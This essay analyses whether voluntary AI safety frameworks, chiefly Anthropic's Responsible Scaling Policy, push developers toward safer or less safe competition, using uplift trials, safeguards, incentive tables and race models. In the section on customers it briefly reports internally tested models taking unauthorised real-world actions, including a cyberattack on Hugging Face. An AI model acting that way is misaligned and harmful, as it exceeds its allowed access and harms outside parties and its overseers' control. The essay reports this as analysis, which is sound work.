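# The race-to-the-top argument for voluntary AI safety frameworks

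## What safety frameworks are and what they were meant to do to rivals

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The developer usually names a few dangerous abilities, describes the tests it will run for them, and commits to stronger protections if a model has them. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote the first such framework and used "catastrophic" to mean events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

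Anthropic published that document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and a larger group of companies promised to publish their own in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Supporters argue that a developer that moves first on safety gives its rivals a reason to match it, and they call the result a race to the top. Critics expect a race to the bottom, in which developers gain by spending less on safety than their rivals.

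METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had been developing the idea under its earlier name, ARC Evals, before Anthropic adopted it, and Anthropic thanked the group for inspiring its approach. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, listed what a good framework should contain. The developer should specify which abilities would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models, what protections it needs in the meantime, and how it will test for warning signs. It should also be prepared to pause if its protections fall behind, and give outsiders a way to check that it keeps its commitments. METR thought that wide adoption of good frameworks would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as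 a substitute for regulation.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level pairs a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. The levels in the 2023 version were as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
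|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that poses a risk of catastrophe (a chess program, or a language model from 2018) | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves; training the model to refuse harmful requests; a usage policy |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that criminal or terrorist groups are unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers fail to extract seriously dangerous help |
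| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined in 2023 | Left undefined in 2023 |

The scheme's main commitment was that Anthropic would stop training or delay release if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. This only works if the company notices the danger in time, so Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. Anthropic also aimed to set the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still about sixfold below the level that worried the company. Because this margin was wider than the gap between tests, a model should not be able to pass from safe to dangerous between tests.

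In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an ASL to mean only a set of safeguards, and separately listed the capability thresholds at which a model would need them.

### From test to safeguard: help with biological weapons

The clearest case of a framework in operation is the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

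To find out where Claude Opus 4 stood, Anthropic ran a trial described in the model's system card, the report it publishes alongside a new model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use a version of Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric covering the main steps. The control group averaged 25 percent and the group with the model averaged 63 percent, an "uplift" of 2.53 times.

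Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was a little under the lower limit, but the groups were small and their scores varied widely. Other evidence suggested a higher risk. On one of two long virology exercises, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 mark at which Anthropic would count the ability as present. On the other, it scored 0.72, in a middle zone that called for more testing. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days trying to get dangerous help out of the model and reported substantially more risk at some steps of the process. However, every participant in the trial made critical errors, and a written plan is a weak stand-in for laboratory work, as Anthropic acknowledged.

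The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, produced an uplift of 1.70 times and stayed at ASL-2.

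Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes two kinds of safeguards. The first limits what users can get from the model. Separate programs called classifiers monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around them. The second protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that copying them over a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft.

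### What "voluntary" means

No regulator took part in that decision. Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the trial and interpreted the result. It can also rewrite the policy, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth. The board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic publishes a log of the changes.

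According to a log entry dated May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company first applied the ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It argued that the danger came mostly from large numbers of people getting past a model's protections, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company's own governance had to agree to the change.

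Companies also judge their own compliance. Anthropic's review of its framework's first year, which it has kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), found that it had completed one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The delay was small, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic disclosed it, but Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and then extended the interval to six months in the new version of the policy.

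Later versions of the policy add some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and about once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers of the most capable models to publish some kind of framework. Anthropic addresses those rules in separate documents and still describes its own policy as voluntary.

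### The four purposes

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it listed the four things it had hoped the original would do and assessed each one (Anthropic, 2026).

The first purpose was to create internal pressure. If a model cannot launch without certain safeguards, the teams that want to launch it have a reason to get the safeguards built. According to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months. He also told other companies that missing a safety deadline should directly affect their ability to train models and ship products on time. Anthropic considers the internal pressure a success and credits it for the classifiers.

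The second was the race to the top, which Anthropic defines as a situation where companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". Anthropic hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, which would eventually become industry standards or inform laws. It counts this as a success too, citing OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the new laws. But Anthropic has a stake in that conclusion, and the order of events alone doesn't show that its example influenced anyone.

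The third purpose was to build consensus about risk. Anthropic expected that once a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would apply the safeguards itself and use its test results to persuade other developers and governments to act as well. By Anthropic's own account this mostly failed, and the Claude Opus 4 trial helps to explain why. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the slower studies were too ambiguous to establish that it was high. That uncertainty was a good enough reason for Anthropic to be careful with its own model, but a poor argument for asking competitors to spend money.

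The last purpose was to coordinate with governments later. Anthropic knew that some safeguards for very capable models would be beyond any single company. The usual example is protecting model weights from the best-resourced state hackers, which a RAND report that Anthropic cites describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time such models arrived. In 2026, it concluded that government action had been slow and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

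Internal pressure could work even if there were only one AI developer. The other purposes all depend on what others do, and only the race to the top depends on competitors responding voluntarily.

### Two claims about rivals

People who defend the race to the top often combine two claims. The competitive claim is that a developer loses something, such as recruits, customers or good press, if it fails to match a rival's safety practice. The norm-setting claim is that early frameworks define what counts as responsible conduct, so that people come to judge every developer by them.

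Suppose one developer starts letting outside biologists test its models before release. Several engineers turn down jobs at a rival and cite the testing as their reason, so the rival brings in biologists too, to stop losing engineers. The competitive claim holds in this case. The norm-setting claim fails, though, if no one else regards such testing as a duty and nobody would object if the rival quietly dropped it when hiring got easier.

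Now suppose that the engineers do not care about the practice, and the rival loses no staff or sales by ignoring it. Two years later, a legislator drafting a bill wants to know what a careful developer does. The only written procedure is the first developer's, so it becomes the starting point for the law, and journalists start asking the rival why it has nothing similar. The practice has become the standard for developers, although the market never rewarded it.

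The two effects can reinforce each other, because a company that falls short of a shared expectation may find it harder to hire. Anthropic has described both. In 2023 Amodei spoke of companies and countries building on each other's ideas, which is closer to norm-setting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the aim as making safety something on which AI companies compete. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combined the two, describing the race to the top as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. His main example was recruitment. He asks new hires who chose Anthropic for some safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. That is evidence for the competitive claim, though it comes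 from one executive's experience and he names neither the practices nor the companies.

The better evidence for the norm-setting claim comes from law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. This could be true even if no developer ever lost a customer or an engineer for lacking a framework.

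The claims can also fail in different ways. Competitive pressure lasts only as long as recruits, customers or reporters care about the practice and can tell who follows it. A norm may outlive that interest, but it passes on whatever the early frameworks contained. If the first companies to write them chose vague thresholds or left themselves wide discretion, later adopters can do the same and still look responsible.

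## The race-to-the-top argument, premise by premise

Whether the pressure comes from the market or from a norm, several things have to go right between one developer publishing a safety framework and another developer becoming safer. The race-to-the-top argument needs five premises:

1. Outsiders can see what the leading developer does about safety and compare it with what its rivals do.
2. A rival that does not match the leader pays a price.
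3. Matching costs the rival less than paying that price, leaving the business or discrediting the leader.
4. A rival that matches the leader on paper also changes what it does.
5. Standards keep rising.

If standards stop rising but the other premises hold, the rivals still become safer, though perhaps not safe enough for the next generation of models. If any other premise fails, they may not become safer at all.

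### Can outsiders see and compare safety practices?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, makes the best case that voluntary frameworks can push companies to compete on safety. He puts little weight on the frameworks' wording and more on what companies publish under them. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and the overall level of risk. It also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces these documents to be good. But if other companies commit to publishing the same kinds of document, outsiders can compare them, and a company with a thin report will look bad next to one with a thorough report. He adds that the amount of pressure depends on how concerned people are about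 AI risk in general, so it may change from year to year.

People have compared frameworks in this way for some time. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), started from an earlier comparison in which Anthropic had done best on this subject. It then checked Anthropic's policy against UK government guidance and found that the policy needed work on several points. Rivals also read each other's documents. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests Anthropic used to rule out dangerous skill at AI research.

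All of this compares documents, which may be a poor guide to conduct. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies" and argues that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Karnofsky similarly admits that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have or how capable their unreleased models are. If a well-informed rival can't tell, a journalist or a job applicant has little chance. Even the leader's reports are largely self-assessments, and GovAI notes that Anthropic decides what to redact.

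Defenders can answer that outsiders don't need to see everything. An outsider who can't inspect a company can still notice that it publishes nothing, or that it turns away a reviewer whom its rival has let in. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover some models that it uses only internally, which GovAI says no other frontier developer does in a structured way. The defenders' answer works best for practices that leave a record. Benton also wants minimum standards for frameworks and independent assessments of whether companies meet them. He asks the public to demand these, which suggests he doesn't expect competition to produce them.

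### What does a laggard lose?

Customers, staff, the press, investors or lawmakers could penalize a company that falls behind on safety, but the evidence for this varies widely from group to group.

**Business customers** can influence a developer most directly, because they can take their money elsewhere. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile by the investment firm inter.capital, credits Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research for its appeal to regulated industries. The firm was writing for people interested in Anthropic's shares, so it had some reason to flatter the company. Model quality seems to matter more to customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. That was a slowdown for Anthropic, which he connects with a period when the quality of its models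 slipped relative to OpenAI's.

Safeguards can also annoy customers. Karnofsky describes Anthropic's staff dealing with complaints when its classifiers blocked harmless requests, and deciding which customers should get exemptions. A rival with looser filters can sell its product more easily.

The reply is that customers do care about safety when it protects them. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). A bank would not want to run an agent that might do the same from its own network. But a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon protects everyone equally, so the bank gets no special benefit from using that model. Customers are therefore likely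 to reward reliability more than the protections against catastrophe that make up most of a safety framework.

**Staff** are a more promising source of pressure. Relatively few people know how to build frontier models, and many of them worry about the technology. In July 2026, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Unlike outsiders, they also see firsthand how their employers operate. If such people prefer a careful employer, a careless one will struggle to hire. Amodei says he has observed this with Anthropic's recruits.

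The resignations of 2026 give this idea mixed support. David Robinson's resignation fits it best. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that the company releases products, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). He also told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

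Robinson, an experienced employee, left OpenAI over safety, as the argument predicts. But OpenAI had published a framework almost three years earlier, and he objected to the company's haste and culture, so copying the leader's rules more closely would not have kept him.

Jacob Coxon's resignation fits less well, because he left the company that is supposed to be the leader. Coxon had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he announced in September that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate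 to the pressure it was under, rather than fake, and said he was leaving the industry.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

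The race to the top depends on where people go when they leave a company. An engineer who moves from a careless developer to a careful one hurts the first and helps the second. Leaving the industry hurts whichever company last employed the engineer, which in Coxon's case was Anthropic.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, wants many more people to make Coxon's choice. In his open letter of October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepted that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. He would rather people who prioritize safety worked at non-profits like LawZero, which he founded and to which Canada and Germany have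 just committed more than $200 million.

If safety-minded staff took his advice, the companies that had recruited the most of them would lose the most, which would reward the laggards. This objection would probably not persuade Bengio, who rejects each company's claim that it must get there first because only it would act morally. Defenders of the race to the top can still see benefits in the departures. They raise public concern, which on Karnofsky's account adds to the pressure on every developer, and some of those who leave go on to check the companies from outside, as Benton is doing at METR.

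The press can certainly damage an AI company's reputation over safety. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a newsletter by Hopkins (2026), reports that Coxon's post drew 104 million views and that The Wall Street Journal covered it within hours. Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes until then, while most of the public criticism went to OpenAI, so a reputation for safety seems to have had some value.

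But reporters are also drawn to broken promises. The picture caption in The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), a report on Coxon's resignation, noted that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. A developer that never made such a pledge cannot be criticised for dropping it, so a rival watching the coverage could reasonably conclude that it should publish a framework but promise as little as possible in it.

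**Investors** lose money if a developer causes a disaster, which gives them some reason to favour care. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public had about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

These are mostly risks to the value of the shares, however. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company told the public little about the risks they face. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however many people a disaster harms. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads the filing as a warning that the company will lose to its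 rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself. If Anthropic had expected investors to reward spending on safety, it would have presented itself differently.

Anthropic has tried to shield itself from its shareholders instead of relying on them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in the company's charter. When Anthropic first announced in June that it planned to go public, commentators worried that shareholders would force it to speed up. *Anthropic files to go public*, for example, argued that shareholders reward growth and speed far more reliably than restraint. The voting rules make it harder for shareholders to force Anthropic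 to speed up, but they also leave investors who want more safety with little power to insist on it.

**Lawmakers** can put the most pressure on developers, because they can make a safeguard compulsory. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care enormously about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry down, so they find it much easier to require something that developers already do. A developer that moves first can therefore put pressure on its rivals by showing that a safeguard works. The results so far are modest. Several governments now require frameworks, but Karnofsky sees no law close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

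Governments can also punish the leader. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit all lawful military uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic's safety framework did not include these limits on military use, but a rival could still take the episode as evidence that a company sometimes loses more by holding to a limit than by having none.

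### Is matching cheaper than the alternatives?

A small example shows how large the penalty for skimping on safeguards has to be. Suppose two developers each earn 10, and safeguards cost 3. A developer that skimps takes 2 from a rival that has safeguards, perhaps because it launches sooner or refuses fewer requests. If only one has safeguards, the other visibly lags and loses *r* in total through the reactions of customers, staff, the press, investors and lawmakers.

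| | The rival has safeguards | The rival has none |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has safeguards | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 |
| The developer has none | 10 + 2 − *r* = 12 − *r* | 10 |

If the rival has safeguards, a developer earns 7 by matching and 12 − *r* by skimping. Matching earns more only when *r* is more than 5, which is the 3 a developer saves by skimping on safeguards plus the 2 it takes from the rival. If *r* is zero, a developer earns more without safeguards whatever the rival does, so neither adopts them.

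Now let *r* be 6. If both developers have safeguards, neither wants to drop them, because its earnings would fall from 7 to 6. But if neither has them, neither wants to start, because a lone adopter's earnings fall from 10 to 5. Neither is lagging in that case, so *r* has no effect. Even a developer that correctly expects its rival to follow would lose by adopting safeguards, because its earnings would still fall from 10 to 7.

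Anyone who makes the race-to-the-top argument therefore has to explain where an *r* above 5 comes from and why the first developer moves at all. In this example, concern about safety can explain the first move, though profit can't, and the hope of influencing rivals can change the decision. Suppose the first developer values having safeguards at 4, on top of what it earns. If it expects the rival to ignore it, moving is worth 5 + 4 = 9, which is less than the 10 it gets by not moving, so it doesn't move. If it expects the rival to follow, moving is worth 7 + 4 = 11, so it moves.

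Anthropic fits this second case because it hoped from the start that other companies would follow. A developer could also move first because it expects a law to require the safeguards soon, so it is only giving up the 3 early.

A cost of 3 may be fairly realistic for the safeguards that Anthropic has already built. Anthropic says that it put the ASL-3 protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, and a follower should find them cheaper because someone else has already worked out how to build them. The cost of the next level looks much higher. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from state-backed hackers as soon as Anthropic might need to would mean pausing development, potentially for years, or something close to it. In the example, the cost would approach the whole 10, and it is hard to imagine a penalty for lagging that would make matching worthwhile.

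A rival under that kind of pressure has other options. It could stop building frontier models, which would remove one competitor without making any of the others safer. Or it could try to discredit the leader as alarmist or self-serving. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. In that case *r* is negative, because the laggard benefits from not following the leader.

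He responds by narrowing the argument. He says companies should seek the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain" and set ambitious but achievable goals. This makes it much more plausible that matching is less burdensome than the alternatives. But it also gives up on competition as a way to spread the most burdensome safeguards, which may be the ones the most capable models need.

### Does a match on paper change conduct?

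Writing a framework is cheap. Suppose the laggard in the example spends 0.5 to publish one and changes nothing else. If outsiders can't tell this from real matching, it avoids *r* and keeps the 2 it takes from its rival, so it earns 11.5, compared with 7 if it actually matched its rival. The historical example usually cited as a warning about this is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme.

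Karnofsky largely accepts the point. If a company makes a commitment only to look good, he expects it to have little or no effect and the company to abandon it once it becomes inconvenient. His experience inside Anthropic, where some people took written commitments seriously, persuades him that they can matter. Reliably blocking dangerous requests depended on many teams with different managers and other priorities, including those that ran the product, answered customers and worked with partners who sell Claude on their own platforms. A public goal backed by the leadership gave them all a reason to cooperate. Later, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Karnofsky is unsure, though, whether this goal deserved all the effort.

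Written commitments can also change conduct for the worse. Under its old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. A rival that copied the strict version of the policy would have faced the same incentive, perhaps without staff who would notice it.

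Karnofsky has since changed his view of how a race to the top works. He used to imagine that companies would compete over the text of their policies, and that strict policies would then force them to behave well. He now expects companies to adopt frameworks first. Those with committed employees then do something good in the spirit of the framework, and other companies compete to match what they can see of those efforts. Outside pressure might even lead an indifferent company to hire people who care, provided that the pressure depends on what companies do as well as what they write.

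This account is more believable, and it depends heavily on employees. If the people Bengio is addressing leave, fewer insiders will remain to put a framework into practice, and other companies will have fewer good examples to copy.

### Do standards keep rising?

One way to keep standards rising is for the leading developer to promise to adopt rivals' better safeguards. GovAI reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and the cost is comparable. If every major developer promised the same and could see the others' practices, any improvement that could be matched at comparable cost would spread. New practices also help, because a rival that has matched Anthropic's framework can then come under pressure to match its Risk Reports.

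But standards can also fall, and the most important retreat so far came from the leader. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind, and it turned protection against theft by state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI worries that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return. Outsiders judge a laggard by its distance from the leader, so when the leader lowers its standards, the laggard faces less pressure even if it changes nothing.

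Karnofsky's defence is that no frontier company would have paused on its own for long, so little is lost by giving up the implied promise to do so. Anthropic also kept every safeguard it already had. GovAI largely accepts the reasoning and prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company will not keep. It does think something was lost, because the old pledge had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate protection, which can make a company more careful even if it would probably have broken the pledge eventually.

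Even if safety standards never fall, they may rise too slowly to keep up with the models. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, its leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, too soon for the matching safeguards to be ready. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much, a problem that economists study with race models. He can accept that Anthropic's example made other companies safer than they would otherwise have been. But he fears that models will become dangerous faster than safeguards improve, in which case a rival that matched the leader's safeguards would be as unprepared as the leader.

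## Why competition might lower safety instead

The race-to-the-bottom argument assumes that developers gain a lot from being first and that safety work slows them down. One developer cuts precautions to move faster, and its rivals do the same to keep up. The first developer therefore gains no lasting lead and has a reason to cut again. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but with more dangerous systems. This can happen even if every developer would have preferred a slower and safer race.

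### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this argument into a mathematical model that later studies of AI races still cite. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters.

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
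- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
- That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which makes little difference if µ is 10 but a great deal if µ is 0.1.

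Suppose two teams are competing, enmity and µ are both 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI would avoid disaster 80 percent of the time, and losing is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning adds about 0.008 to its expected value. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

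The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where the gain from a further cut would equal the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had kept full precautions, each would still have won half the time, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5. With *n* teams, the safety level is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

### More rivals and more information

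The next table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger because it makes losing worse. Extra teams also raise it, because each team then has less to lose by cutting safety. When no team knows anything about capability, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut harms the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five.

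Information raises the danger because teams can see when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. The second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the gap, so the leader chooses the highest level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can take complete precautions.

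There are exceptions. If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', only the weak ones take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and µ are low.

Developers that follow safety frameworks often publish how capable their models are, so the result about information seems to count against the frameworks. The race to the top depends on outsiders knowing how careful each developer is and on somebody penalizing the careless ones, but the model leaves this out. No customer, employee or lawmaker in it reacts to a team's safety level, so the penalty *r* from the previous section is zero. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot respond to each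 other's conduct.

The reward for being first is large, and Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom. They also find that companies may instead hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, and may then release products too slowly.

### What one careful developer can achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much competition for a commercial prize affects the risk of catastrophe. He models three companies passing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming human scientists in every field. He assumes, based on a published scenario, that each company spends half of its computing power on making its models more capable, and that the period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75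 percent chance of catastrophe. In his model, that chance would drop to 12 percent if arriving early no longer helped a company win the prize.

He then compares a rule that binds all three companies with restraint by one. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent. If one company adopted the same pace alone, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, but the risk would fall only to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the rule. Under other assumptions about the size of the prize, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

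Spending more on safety also reduces risk less than it should. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the companies move 75 percent into capability research and the risk falls only to 54 percent. The added safety makes speed less dangerous, so they go faster. Even a successful race to the top has this problem, because companies could match each other's safeguards and use the reduced risk as a reason to go faster.

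*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about setting an example. In its model, too, more firms means more speed and less safety. In a crowded enough market, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. But according to the University of Chicago's account of the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more carefully should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

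A safety commitment supports the race to the top if rivals believe it. But a framework that its developer can rewrite is weak evidence of future restraint, especially after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Some frameworks also let a developer relax its standards if competitors do not adopt similar ones.

### Why ordinary incentives may fall short

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, attribute this to regulation, liability and market forces, which make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought AI companies faced weaker forms of the same incentives.

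Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and few can judge a complex AI model before using it. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to find out if a failure might be irreversible. A developer's reputation depends on the same information. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are also too spread out for anyone to blame on a single developer. The developer itself may not know how dangerous its system is, and so could underinvest in safety without meaning to.

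Lawsuits are meant to make companies pay when they harm people who never bought the product. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so a developer has little extra financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times worse than one that would bankrupt it. Lawsuits also come after the harm, as do many fines. If one company suddenly pulled far ahead, it might be able to use its AI to undermine its competitors before courts or customers could react.

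Regulators can act earlier, but they need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Governments have done more since 2019, and the laws that now require safety frameworks reduce the information problem a little but do much less about the harm to outsiders.

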